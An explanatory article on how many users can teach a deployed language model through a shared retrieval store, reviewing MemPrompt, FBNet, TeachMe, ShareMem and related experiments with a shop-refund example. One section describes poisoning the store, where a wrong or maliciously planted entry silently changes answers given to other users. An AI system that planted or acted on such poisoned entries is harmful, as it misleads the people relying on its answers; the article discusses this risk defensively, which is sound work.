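# How many users can teach a deployed language model through a shared knowledge store

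## What does it mean for many users to teach a deployed language model?

A large language model produces text by running its input through its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training. Once the model is in public use ("deployed"), what users type ordinarily doesn't change its parameters, but users can still teach the system that surrounds the model. Many assistants keep a searchable collection of short texts and copy the relevant ones into the model's input before it answers. Anyone who adds a text to that collection changes some later answers, including answers to other people if they share the collection.

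A shared store is a collection of this kind that several people write to. Each item in it, called an entry, may be a fact, a correction, a preference or a procedure. The contributor is the person, or the software agent acting for a person, whose input became the entry. The idea predates current products. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) described a program that attached a stored correction to any similar question that the same user or a different one asked later.

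### Why the model itself stays fixed

Developers normally train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that freezing the parameters gives evaluators a fixed object to examine, so their findings hold until the developer issues a new version. A model that kept learning from its users would drift away from the one that passed the tests. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things. This could include what a model learned about refusing harmful requests, which is stored in the same parameters as everything else.

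Most assistants run on a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. One exception is Trajectory, a startup whose platform, Inc. Russia reports, collects feedback from its clients' applications and automatically retrains open-source models on it. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes the usual practice in 2026 as keeping large databases of text files, from which software inserts pieces into the model's input, aiming for the right moment but sometimes missing it.

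Suppose a shop runs a support assistant for its staff, and the underlying model was not trained on the shop's rule that refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval. The shop could try to teach the assistant the rule by retraining the model, editing its parameters, or including the rule in its input.

Retraining means preparing examples that contain the rule and training the model further on them. The rule is then stored in the model's parameters, so the model needs no extra machinery when it answers. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the drawbacks. Each new fact requires another round of training, facts are hard to locate in the parameters, and methods for removing them are immature. If the threshold changes to 300 euros next spring, the shop has to train the model again.

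Editing is more targeted and alters the model's parameters to change particular pieces of knowledge, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes as often taking the form of a subject, a relation and an object. The refund rule would become something like "refund above 200 euros – requires – manager's approval". *K-Edit* (2025) points out that editing leaves the model's architecture and code unchanged, whereas a retrieval system needs a database and may need several calls to the model per question. But edits can weaken when someone later fine-tunes the edited model, that is, trains it further on some narrower body of text. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that editing performance fell by 38.10% on average when the later training changed all the parameters, and by 28.71% and 29.88% under LoRA and DoRA, two methods that use less compute by training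 only a small number of additional parameters. The test models included GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, both old by now, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models.

The remaining option is to leave the parameters unchanged. The shop stores the rule as text, and a program adds that text to the model's input whenever a question seems to call for it. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Du notes that models sometimes ignore the text they receive or use it inconsistently, a weakness that retraining lacks. The great advantage of RAG is that the rule stays separate from the model, so someone can delete an entry that turns out to be harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no reliable equivalent for removing a harmful pattern from the parameters. This separation matters more with many contributors, because an operator can record who wrote each entry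 and when, whereas training on everyone's messages at once would blend them.

### From one employee's message to another's answer

The shop chooses a shared store. Two of its employees, Ines and Tom, use the same assistant in separate conversations.

1. Ines notices that the assistant has waved through a large refund, and she types: "Refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval." The system saves this as an entry, either in her words or in a model's rewording of them.
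2. The system indexes the entry. It files the text along with details such as author and date, and computes whatever the search program will need in order to find it again.
3. A week later Tom asks: "A customer wants 260 euros back for a broken coffee machine. Can I send it today?"
4. The retriever, which is the search program, ranks the entries in the store by how relevant they appear to Tom's question and returns the top few.
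5. The system joins the shop's standing instructions, the returned entries and Tom's question into one text, the prompt.
6. The model reads the prompt and answers that Tom should get a manager's approval first, since 260 euros is over the limit.

Tom sees an answer but not Ines's message. Unless the system displays its sources, he can't tell that the answer draws on a colleague's remark.

Step 1 often happens without any user writing an entry. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for organisations in which each employee has a personal copy of the same agent. A language model extracts reusable procedures from finished work and adds them to the employee's own collection. It then passes accepted changes to a second model-run step that merges them into a pool for everyone, so employees teach their colleagues by doing their own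 work.

Du puts the reading half of the loop into a formula:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the system does at step $t$ (in the example, the answer), $x_t$ is the input, $M_t$ is the memory at that step, $R$ is the function that reads from it, and $g_t$ is the current goals. The model is $\pi_\theta$, and its parameters $\theta$ have no time index because they don't change. A companion formula turns $M_t$ into $M_{t+1}$ after each step. In a well-designed system, this update not only adds entries but also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. Everything users teach is stored in $M$. Du's formula describes a single agent, but it also fits the many-user case if we read $x_t$ as coming from Tom and the relevant part of $M_t$ as coming from Ines.

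The system's behaviour can change even while the model's parameters stay fixed. An evaluator who tested the shop's model last month tested the same parameters that are running today, but the system would have answered Tom's question differently then.

### How the retriever finds an entry

Step 4 is important because an entry has no effect on the answer unless the retriever selects it. Retrievers use two main techniques, often together.

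The older technique compares words. Its standard formula, BM25, raises an entry's score for each word it shares with the question, and raises it more for words that few entries contain. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and longer entries score lower. This works badly in the example because Tom's question shares only "a" and "euros" with Ines's rule, and both words are common in a shop's knowledge store. An unrelated entry about descaling the staff coffee machine would probably rank higher.

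Search by embeddings compares the approximate meanings of texts. A separate neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and is trained to give texts on similar subjects similar embeddings. The retriever computes the embedding of Tom's question and looks for the entries with the closest embeddings. A request for money back and a rule about refunds should have similar embeddings even if they share no words. Embedding search is worse than word search at distinguishing exact strings, because two part numbers that differ in one digit may have almost the same embedding.

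The retriever returns Ines's rule because the rule is about refunds. The model then has to compare 260 with 200, since neither technique does that arithmetic.

According to Du, embedding search is the default in agent memory, often combined with BM25 and filters on details such as date or task. In a common design, a fast search lists candidates and a slower model rescores them, reading each one alongside the question. Hu and colleagues use roughly this design. Their retriever takes up to 25 candidates from each collection, rescores them, and gives the agent five entries in total, chosen from the employee's own and the shared ones together. The agent never sees the rest, however good they are. Retrieval can also fail because the question contains too little to search on. Du gives the case of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions earlier.

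### Personal, team and public stores

A personal memory has one contributor and one reader, who are the same person. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes this type of memory for the assistant Claude, made of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. If the shop's assistant had only personal memories, Ines's correction would have improved only the answers she received. If she had been wrong about the rule, the error would also have affected only her.

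A team store, such as the shop's, serves people who share an employer or a project. Among real products, GitHub's Copilot Memory records facts about a code repository for its coding assistant and makes them available to every user of the feature who works on that repository. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes a version for workplace chat, in which a decision recorded in one open channel is available to colleagues asking in another. A good deal of the research still assumes one user per memory. *AIM* (2026), a proposal for a memory with private and shared parts, claims that existing agent memories serve only individual users, a claim that was already too strong when the paper appeared.

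In a public store, the contributors and readers are strangers with no common employer to set rules or settle disputes. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a trial version of a public store where software agents post open questions, discoveries made while debugging, and "blueprints". A single product can also include more than one kind of store, as *cq exchange* from Mozilla.ai does by offering private areas alongside a public commons.

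### Facts, preferences and procedures

How far an entry is useful to someone other than its contributor depends a great deal on what sort of entry it is.

Ines's rule is a fact about the shop, so it holds for Tom as well as for her, but it would be false in the shop next door. An entry's scope is the users, tasks or circumstances for which it holds. A fact transfers well within its scope and not at all outside it. GitHub enforces this limit by using a repository's facts only for work on that repository.

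A preference applies to one person. If Ines likes answers without a greeting, Tom may still want one. Classifications made for single-user systems can hide this. Du, for instance, files general knowledge under "semantic memory", with examples that include both a company rule about replacing damaged goods and one user's preference for dates in the form DD/MM/YYYY. A system with one user per memory can store the two together. A shared store needs to treat them differently, because a colleague wants the replacement rule but may well prefer another date format.

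Procedures describe how to do a task, such as opening an order, checking the amount, requesting approval if necessary and then issuing the refund. They tend to be the knowledge most reusable by other people, though they are seldom free of personal preferences. Hu and colleagues give the example of a coding procedure that colleagues could reuse but that includes its contributor's preferences for naming variables. Their system instructs the model that writes shared entries to replace such preferences with a pointer to the kind of preference needed, which is then filled in from the receiving user's own memory. They compared this with a variant that also retrieved other users' preferences, labelled as hints without authority. On VitaBench 2.0, a test of personalised assistance, the variant had lower average success with all four models they tried. The gap was 3.2 percentage points for one model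 and under 0.2 for another, which suggests that other people's preferences reduce success, but by uneven amounts.

The wording of an entry also doesn't always reveal its kind. Ines might be a trainee whose supervisor told her that refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval, meaning only the refunds she handles. She would have typed the same sentence, but if it were stored as a fact about the shop, experienced staff would go to a manager for no reason.

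### Whoever can write to the store can change what others are told

The loop that carried Ines's rule to Tom would have carried any other sentence just as well. If she had typed 2,000 instead of 200, Tom would have sent the 260 euros without asking. Someone could also make that change on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning the store. When GitHub (2026) tested the memory system it had built for Copilot, its biggest concern was outdated, incorrect and maliciously planted memories. Du warns that a single bad write can affect many later steps, because what the system reads shapes what it does and, in turn, what it writes next.

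The model has difficulty catching such errors because a store is most useful for information missing from its training, such as one shop's refund policy, and the model has nothing to compare those entries with. Checking is somewhat easier for code, since GitHub attaches to each repository fact a reference to the supporting lines, which the assistant can read, but Ines's rule came with no such reference.

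The shop could let only managers write entries. That would prevent most mischief and most mistakes by junior staff, but it would also have excluded Ines, the one who noticed that the assistant was getting refunds wrong.

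## How does a stored correction change later answers?

Ines's rule was easy to reuse because she happened to phrase it as a rule. Many corrections are about a single answer, and they help later only if the system can apply them to new questions. In 2021 and 2022 a small group of researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University built three systems that attempted this with frozen models. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, groups them as memories of user feedback. The models are weak by today's standards, so the scores are out of date, but several of the problems remain.

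### FBNet trains a second model to apply corrections

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) started from an existing model that writes plans for everyday goals. For the goal of seeing an alligator, the model listed sensible steps, but its plan allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. A user could respond with "Get in a car before driving".

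The system, FBNet, passes this remark and the faulty plan to a corrector, which is separate from the model that wrote the plan and is trained to turn such remarks into specific edits. Ordinary code then makes the edit. The researchers trained and tested the corrector on 1,542 examples from crowdworkers. They asked these workers to explain each mistake as if to a five-year-old, so that the remarks would be general enough to apply to more than one plan. One plan left out the step of opening a car before taking a blanket out of it, and the remark was that a person needs to open the door before taking something out.

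FBNet's memory stores each faulty plan with the remark about it. When a new plan comes in, the system searches for a stored plan with a very similar embedding. If it finds one, it gives that plan's remark to the corrector.

The first experiment left out the memory and tested only whether the corrector could turn remarks into the right edits. Given a remark written for the plan in question, it produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version trained without remarks. The abstract describes the gain as up to 30 points. Exact matching understates the corrector's accuracy, since 36% of a sample of 50 failures were the right edit in different words.

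When the researchers supplied remarks that belonged to other plans, the score dropped to 3%, compared with 3.5% with no feedback. They concluded that no feedback is better than misleading feedback. That may well be true, but such a small difference is hardly evidence for it. The result does suggest that the corrector depended almost entirely on getting the right remark.

The second experiment tested the memory. The researchers took 72 test plans and made a close relative of each, sometimes by swapping in a synonym but more often by analogy, so that a plan for lifting blinds became one for opening an oven door. They mixed the relatives in with the originals and let the memory fill up as the system worked through them. Tandon and colleagues' abstract reports a gain of up to 7 points on new examples, but their detailed results show exact matches rising from 5 of the 72 plans (6.9%) to 12 (16.7%),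 a gain of nearly 10 points. Supplying the right remark by hand raised the number to 16, so the search caused some of the failures, but the corrector's own limits caused far more.

### MemPrompt corrects the model's reading of the question

FBNet needed a trained corrector and the data to train it. MemPrompt needed neither, because GPT-3 could act on a clarification in its prompt as long as the prompt also included a few examples of how to do so.

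Madaan and colleagues also had users correct GPT-3's understanding of a question instead of its answer. Someone who asks a question often doesn't know the answer and so can't correct it, but they do know what they meant. The prompt gets GPT-3 to state its understanding along with its answer. Asked which word is similar to "good", GPT-3 replied that the homophone of good is "wood". A homophone is a word that sounds the same, so the user could see that GPT-3 had taken the question to be about sound, and replied that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The system saves the question as a key and the clarification as its value. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the retriever matches the new question to the stored one and adds the clarification to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed".

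This relies on an assumption that Madaan and colleagues write as

$$x_i \sim x_j \;\Leftrightarrow\; fb_i \sim fb_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two questions, $fb_i$ and $fb_j$ are the clarifications that would fix the model's reading of them, and $\sim$ means "is similar to". Their reason is that a fixed model should make similar mistakes on similar questions, so a clarification that repairs one should repair the other.

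The system needs some way of deciding when two questions are similar enough. For the simpler tasks it computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. MemPrompt attaches a stored clarification only if the similarity passes a threshold of 0.9, and otherwise sends GPT-3 the question alone. A lower threshold would let in more irrelevant clarifications, while a higher one would exclude more useful ones.

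The double arrow in the assumption is too strong, because very different questions can need the same clarification. Madaan and colleagues found this when they asked GPT-3 to judge everyday situations morally. In one situation, Tom hated skating because he had no sense of balance, and in another, Jordyn was trying to improve her soccer skills. Both are about practising to get better, but they share almost no words, so a search that compares the situations themselves will probably miss the connection. The researchers therefore trained a model to guess the feedback for a new situation, then searched the stored feedback for the closest match to that guess. GPT-3 scored 34.4% on this task without any memory, 38.5% with an ordinary embedding search, and 45.2% with the guessing method, so well over half of the improvement came from the better search.

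The table below gives the main results. The middle column is for a cruder alternative that filled every prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit, relevant or not. The moral judgements were too long to leave room for this feedback.

| Task | No memory | Recent feedback in every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations (synonyms, homophones and so on) | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
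| Moral judgement, feedback chosen from ten categories | 48.3% | – | 60.0% |
| Moral judgement, feedback in free text | 34.4% | – | 45.2% |

The jump from 37% to 98% is less impressive than it looks. For both word tasks, the researchers scored GPT-3's stated understanding rather than its answers, although they report that the two almost always agreed. The word-relation questions came from hand-written templates with only five possible meanings. Once the memory held a clarification for a template, the retriever only had to recognise that template when it came up again with a different word. On the unscrambling task, choosing the relevant feedback worked no better than including all the recent feedback, though including it all made the prompts cost about three times as much and was limited by GPT-3's maximum prompt length.

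The moral judgements are closer to what real users might ask, and the gains there were about 11 points. The researchers also sampled cases from the free-text task in which GPT-3 had misunderstood the situation, and attributed 18% of them to the retrieval of an irrelevant entry. In another 50%, an unimportant detail had distracted GPT-3, and poor retrieval accounted for about a third of those.

These tests used a program in place of human users, and its feedback was always correct. The researchers varied how often it gave feedback. With less frequent feedback, the memory filled more slowly, but accuracy eventually caught up.

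### TeachMe, the magnet and the penny

A model can understand what the user means and still answer wrongly because it has its facts wrong. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, built TeachMe to let users find and correct the false fact behind a wrong answer.

TeachMe answers questions by constructing arguments. For each possible answer, a model with 11 billion parameters writes a few premises from which the answer should follow. The system then asks the model whether each premise is true and discards the argument if the model answers no. The highest-scoring remaining argument determines the answer, and the user sees both. The researchers call a statement one of the model's beliefs if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

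In the main TeachMe example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers that it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user disagrees and supplies the missing fact that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tries again with the new fact but still gets the answer wrong, because its second premise is now that a magnet can attract copper. This error would have been hard to guess from the first answer. The user marks the premise as false, and TeachMe then answers that a magnet can't attract a penny.

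The conversation has added two entries to the memory:

- A penny is made of copper.
- A magnet cannot attract copper.

Suppose the user then asks whether a magnet can attract a copper pan. The retriever finds the entry about magnets and copper, and TeachMe answers correctly on the first attempt without needing the penny entry. Because the user found the general error behind the particular one, TeachMe can use the same entry for questions about copper pipes and wires.

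The stored sentence about pennies would also mislead a British user, because Britain has made its pennies from copper-plated steel since 1992, and a magnet picks them up. The sentence contains nothing the retriever could use to identify which country's pennies it is about.

TeachMe retrieves up to five entries with BM25, the word-matching formula, and gives them all to the model as background for writing its arguments. To make sure the model uses every entry, TeachMe also forces it to write one argument beginning with each entry, plus one with no forced beginning, so five entries lead to six arguments for every possible answer. The system still checks these arguments and can reject one built on a user's fact if the model doesn't rate that fact as true.

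### How much the teaching helped

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated teacher on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OBQA and QuaRTz. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, a program added the key fact behind that question to the memory. TeachMe then answered a separate set of test questions with no further teaching. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Storing the key fact for every training question, including those it had answered correctly, would have added only about one more percentage point.

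The gains look smaller still against the same model answering directly, without constructing arguments, which scored 75.2% and 74.1%. With teaching, TeachMe scored 1.8 points higher on each test. The test also favoured the memory, since many test questions depended on the same facts as training questions. QuaRTz was originally divided to avoid this overlap, and the researchers redivided it to restore the overlap. That was reasonable for their purposes, because a memory of corrections can't help with topics that nobody has corrected, but a real deployment might have less overlap.

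In a much smaller trial with people, the researchers picked 31 OBQA questions that depended on just five facts and that TeachMe did badly on. They gave five of the questions to eight colleagues, who each taught the system separately, and kept the other 26 hidden. The teaching took 19 minutes on average and 2.7 actions per question. Afterwards TeachMe got 97% of the taught questions right, and its score on the hidden questions rose from 38% to 55%.

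People could diagnose the model's mistakes, and their corrections carried over to other questions. The size of the gain is harder to generalise, because the hidden questions depended on the same five facts that the teachers were correcting.

### Why stored corrections failed

With eight teachers and 26 hidden questions, there were 208 answers to compare. Teaching changed 41 of them from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. One of the 7 was the answer to a question about which animal breathes water through gills. Before the teaching, TeachMe correctly chose salmon, with penguins scoring almost as high. Afterward, the retriever returned an entry about animals using magnetic patterns to navigate. The entry is unrelated to gills, but adding it to the input shifted the scores slightly, and penguins then scored higher than salmon.

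Correct answers were lost more often in the larger OBQA test than in the trial with people, where the figure was seven out of 208. Teaching turned 74 of the 500 OBQA answers from wrong to right, but the overall score rose by only 4.4 points, or 22 questions, which implies that about 52 answers changed from right to wrong. That is roughly two answers lost for every three gained, compared with one for every six in the trial with people. This may be because the memory was much larger in the OBQA test, so the retriever had many more irrelevant entries to choose from. Accuracy also dipped at one point as the memory grew, which the researchers attributed to distracting facts.

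Some of the gains also came from luck. The researchers examined 50 of the 74 improved answers and found that 12 relied on an irrelevant fact that shared words with the question.

They then sampled 50 questions on which the retrieved entries had failed to help, and sorted them by cause:

- In 54%, the memory contained the right fact but the retriever didn't return it.
- In 24%, nobody had taught the fact.
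- In 12%, the model built a bad argument, nearly always from the right fact.
- In 10%, the model built a good argument for the right answer but scored another one higher.

One retrieval failure occurred on a question about which animal is warm-blooded. The memory contained the fact that mammals are warm-blooded, but the retriever missed it. TeachMe chose the toad over the skunk, with the explanation that animals are warm-blooded.

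The researchers measured the retriever separately and found that its top five results included the right fact for only 51% of questions. Doubling the number of results raised this to 58.8%. They also tried indexing each fact by the question that had prompted it, which is close to what MemPrompt does, and the figure fell to 36.6%. The difference is probably due to what the two systems store. A fact about copper usually mentions copper, but a clarification such as "I want a synonym" has little in common with the questions it applies to, so MemPrompt has to search by question.

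### One cooperative teacher at a time

One person's mistake could not affect another person's answers in either MemPrompt or TeachMe. The eight people who taught TeachMe each started afresh, so nobody received an answer that drew on someone else's entry. Nobody deliberately gave either system false information. TeachMe's largest memory held about 2,000 facts, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected that a deployed system might collect orders of magnitude more.

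Madaan and colleagues listed incompatible entries from different users as a problem for future work, and acknowledged that their assumption of no adversarial feedback was unlikely to hold in the real world. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected facts to conflict when a user is inconsistent, when a fact holds only in some contexts, or when users disagree. They noted that Wikipedia has ways of settling disagreements, but didn't build any into TeachMe. Both teams suggested starting with BeliefBank, an earlier system for keeping a model's answers consistent with each other.

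MemPrompt's similarity assumption can also fail when several users share a memory, because whether an answer is a mistake can depend on who is asking. A songwriter who asks for a word similar to "good" may want a rhyme, in which case GPT-3's original answer, "wood", would have suited them. If the songwriter shares a memory with the user who asked the same question but wanted a synonym, the retriever will find that user's clarification, and GPT-3 will give the songwriter a synonym. Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't help, because the two questions are identical and their similarity is already 1.

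### What later agent memories changed

Current systems still use most of the basic design: a frozen model, a growing set of texts and a search. But in late 2025, *MemoryBench* tested memory systems on their ability to learn from simulated user feedback and found the leading ones far from satisfactory.

The model now often writes the entry itself. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule that described a situation and what to do in it. The average success rate per attempt was 17.0% with Mistral Large and 39.7% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 6.4% and 24.8% for agents that had no memory but could search the bank's policies. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large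 reached 10.3%. The gains are large for a frozen model, but the feedback was always right and the tasks repeated, with only the conversation varying. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

The wording of a stored correction also matters. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested whether agents that were corrected while working on one company applied those corrections to another. Agents often ignored corrections retrieved in the user's own words, but followed commands more reliably. Compliance was 55% with simple retrieval and 95% with a system that rewrites corrections as commands and delivers each one at the step where it applies. The system differs from simple retrieval in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the rewording. The same team also built both the system and the test.

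Vahdat and Vaezipoor also found that similarity search tends to miss formatting rules. An instruction to put "USD" next to amounts of money has nothing in common with a question about Beta Inc., even though it applies to the answer. Their system supplies formatting rules at the start of every task instead of searching for them.

Other designs replace MemPrompt's fixed similarity threshold with a decision about whether an entry fits the query. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model reads a list of file names and opens those that seem relevant. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores each correction with the conditions for using it, and trains a selector that can choose to use no memory at all. In the paper's example, a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly leaves out those who are exactly 18. The correction should help with the next "at least" query, but it would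 introduce an error into a query for people strictly over 18. The two queries are so similar that a similarity threshold could easily let the correction through.

It is still hard to tell how widely a correction applies. *MindMemOS* (2026) picks up corrections from ordinary conversation and tries to exclude from long-term memory those that concern only the current task. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson could apply to this trip, this traveller, similar travellers or everyone, and the rejection alone doesn't show which.

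Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system records who made each correction. It stores conflicting rules together and decides which to apply, if any, when someone asks a relevant question. If that person made one of the conflicting corrections, the system applies their rule. For anyone else, it applies the rule with the most corrections behind it, or no rule if there is no majority. So if Ines had set the refund limit at 200 euros and a colleague had set it at 300, each would get answers based on their own figure, and Tom's answers would use neither.

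## Does what one user teaches help other users?

A shared store is worth having only if it gives people better answers than a private one would. To test this, researchers have to give an agent the same tasks twice, once with only the entries from its own user's work and once with other users' entries as well. Comparing the shared store with no memory at all would exaggerate the benefit of sharing, because some of the gain would come from having any memory.

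Hu and colleagues made the stricter comparison for ShareMem, their workplace system. Sharing usually helped by a few percentage points, and it helped most when users had no relevant experience of their own.

### How ShareMem passes on a procedure

Both of ShareMem's editing steps can add, revise or remove procedures. Suppose Ines's agent exchanges a faulty kettle on a supplier's website. A language model compares the record of that task with up to five similar procedures in Ines's own collection. The model can then add a procedure, replace an old one with a fuller version, remove one that turned out to be wrong, or change nothing.

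If it changes something, the second step compares the change with up to five similar procedures in the shared store and makes its own decision. Tom's agent may already have contributed a good procedure for exchanges, in which case the model might add only a missing step. Deleting a procedure from Ines's collection doesn't automatically delete it from the shared store. In slightly simplified notation, the two steps are:

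$$(E', \Delta) = U_{\text{local}}(E, \tau; N)$$

$$S' = U_{\text{shared}}(S, \Delta; N_S)$$

Here $E$ is Ines's collection, $\tau$ is the record of the finished task, and $\Delta$ is the set of accepted edits. $S$ is the shared store, $N$ and $N_S$ are the similar procedures the model consults at each step, and the primes mark updated versions. The shared update receives $\Delta$ but never $\tau$, so a detail of Ines's task can reach her colleagues only if it appears in $\Delta$.

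When Tom's agent starts a task, the retriever gives priority to procedures with a matching scope. For a task on a website, it looks first for procedures from that site, then from increasingly distant groups of sites. Procedures from other sites can fill only the places left over among the five that the agent receives.

The agent searches only Tom's preferences at the start of the task and can search them again as it works. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system, controls which entries each user may read, but Hu and colleagues point out that an entry doesn't apply to a user just because they are allowed to read it.

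### How much sharing added

The researchers used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks:

- Mind2Web contains recordings of people completing tasks on real websites. The researchers divided the training recordings among 20 simulated users and tested the agents on 252 other tasks, using saved copies of the pages. A step counted as correct only if the agent chose both the right item on the page and the right action.
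- VitaBench 2.0 has 56 users and 771 tasks involving deliveries, purchases in shops and travel. The collections of procedures started empty and grew only from tasks that the agents completed successfully.
- MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows a user's coding rules, which the user states and sometimes changes over many sessions.

The table shows how much higher each model scored with ShareMem than with the same system limited to each user's own memory. The figures are percentage points for Mind2Web and VitaBench, and points on a 100-point scale for MemoryCode.

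| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | +2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +0.94 |

All twelve differences are positive, so sharing probably had an effect, although DeepSeek's gain on MemoryCode is too small to mean much. Sharing helped reliability less. On VitaBench, the share of tasks that Gemini completed in all three attempts fell from 5.06% to 4.93%.

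A user's own preferences mattered far more than anyone else's experience. On VitaBench, Qwen succeeded 7.0% of the time with no memory and 26.9% with the user's preferences. Adding the user's own procedures made no difference, but adding shared ones raised the figure to 29.1%. Qwen did better still with the user's entire raw history. On MemoryCode, the raw history worked badly, but giving Qwen every preference extracted from it beat ShareMem by 3.21 points. Fuller use of each user's own information may therefore provide some of the benefits of sharing.

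Procedures were also much more useful when the agent could look up the preferences they mentioned. On MemoryCode, local and shared procedures together raised Qwen's score by 9.48 points when it could search the user's preferences during the task, but by 1.37 points when it could search them only at the start.

### Users benefit when they lack experience of their own

The 4.10-point figure for Qwen on Mind2Web comes from a setup that favours sharing. Hu and colleagues gave all the training recordings for a website to one simulated user and all the test tasks for that site to another. Each test task therefore went to a user who had no experience of the site, when another user did.

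They then kept the same recordings and test tasks but divided them among the users differently. The middle column shows how often the user doing a task had experience with the same website.

| How the researchers divided the tasks | Own experience of the site | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test tasks to different users | 0% | +4.10 |
| At random | 49.60% | +1.30 |
| Each site's tasks spread evenly | 98.81% | −0.13 |

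When nearly everyone already had relevant experience, sharing added nothing. In the shop, a new employee or someone covering for a colleague would therefore gain the most from the knowledge store, while staff who do the same job every day would gain little. The average benefit in a real organisation would depend on how its people divide the work, so it can't be predicted from the Mind2Web experiment.

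### Agents' own attempts make worse lessons

The Mind2Web procedures came from recordings of people doing the tasks correctly, but a deployed system would mostly have to learn from what its agents did, including their mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by replacing the human recordings with Qwen's attempts at the same 1,009 training tasks, whether or not they succeeded.

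When the agents' attempts replaced the human recordings, ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points, from 46.60% to 40.70%. The score with local memory alone fell by 1.53 points, from 41.92% to 40.39%. In this experiment, sharing added 4.68 points with human recordings but only 0.31 with the agents' attempts. Replacing just a quarter of the recordings lowered ShareMem's score by 2.25 points.

The researchers warn against concluding that a local memory copes better with unreliable evidence. Under this division of tasks, the local memories contained nothing from the website in question, so they influenced the answer less. The shared procedures usually came from the right site, so errors in them mattered more. The change also affected more than the procedures' wording, because the agents received the recordings themselves as examples.

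One remedy is to learn only from attempts that went well. In another experiment, the memories started empty and the agents learned from their attempts as they worked through the test tasks. An attempt could contribute to memory only if a minimum share of its steps were correct. The second and third columns below are for ShareMem.

| Correct steps required | Attempts admitted | Websites covered | Local memory | ShareMem |
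|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 58 | 37.25% | 37.92% |
| 67% | 88 | 41 | 37.06% | 38.27% |
| 75% | 80 | 36 | 37.10% | 38.94% |
| 90% | 43 | 23 | 36.22% | 38.97% |
| 99.9% | 34 | 15 | 34.69% | 37.75% |

Raising the admission standard improved the store's entries but left it with none for many websites. ShareMem did best with a requirement of 75% to 90%. Strict admission hurt local memory more, presumably because each user had so few attempts to learn from. The advantage of sharing therefore grew from 0.67 to 3.06 points, even though ShareMem's own score barely changed.

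These scores are well below those from human recordings. ShareMem's best result, 38.97%, is only about two points higher than the 36.90% Qwen scored without memory in the main experiment.

### Edited stores beat much larger ones

Hu and colleagues also compared ShareMem with a version that added every new procedure except exact copies and never revised or removed any. They ran both with Qwen on three groups of 20 MemoryCode users.

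| Group | Entries, edited | Entries, only added | Score, edited | Score, only added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 462 | 69.34 | 62.74 |
| B | 17 | 467 | 66.94 | 65.70 |
| C | 1 | 493 | 71.67 | 68.60 |

The larger stores were mostly repetition. When the researchers grouped entries with similar wording, the larger stores had seven to nine entries per group and the edited ones had no more than two. An agent receives only five procedures, so several versions of the same advice can leave no room for anything else. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, though, because the version that only added entries also wrote them without seeing the existing ones.

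The store with a single entry is surprising. One procedure that applies to all the coding of 20 people must be very general, and the agents could still use each user's own procedures. Much of the benefit in that group may have come from general advice on working with a user's rules, and little from specific knowledge passed between users.

Editing within each user's collection first also saved work. When the researchers instead sent the full record of every session straight to the shared store, which the model could still edit, building the memories took about twice as much text processing in total. Those stores grew to between 67 and 82 entries, and scores were lower in all three groups, by 0.19 to 5.99 points.

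### Agents applied other people's preferences

The variant of ShareMem that also retrieved other users' preferences did worse on both MemoryCode and VitaBench. Gemma's score on MemoryCode fell from 57.63 to 50.05, below the 56.91 it reached with the user's own preferences and no procedures.

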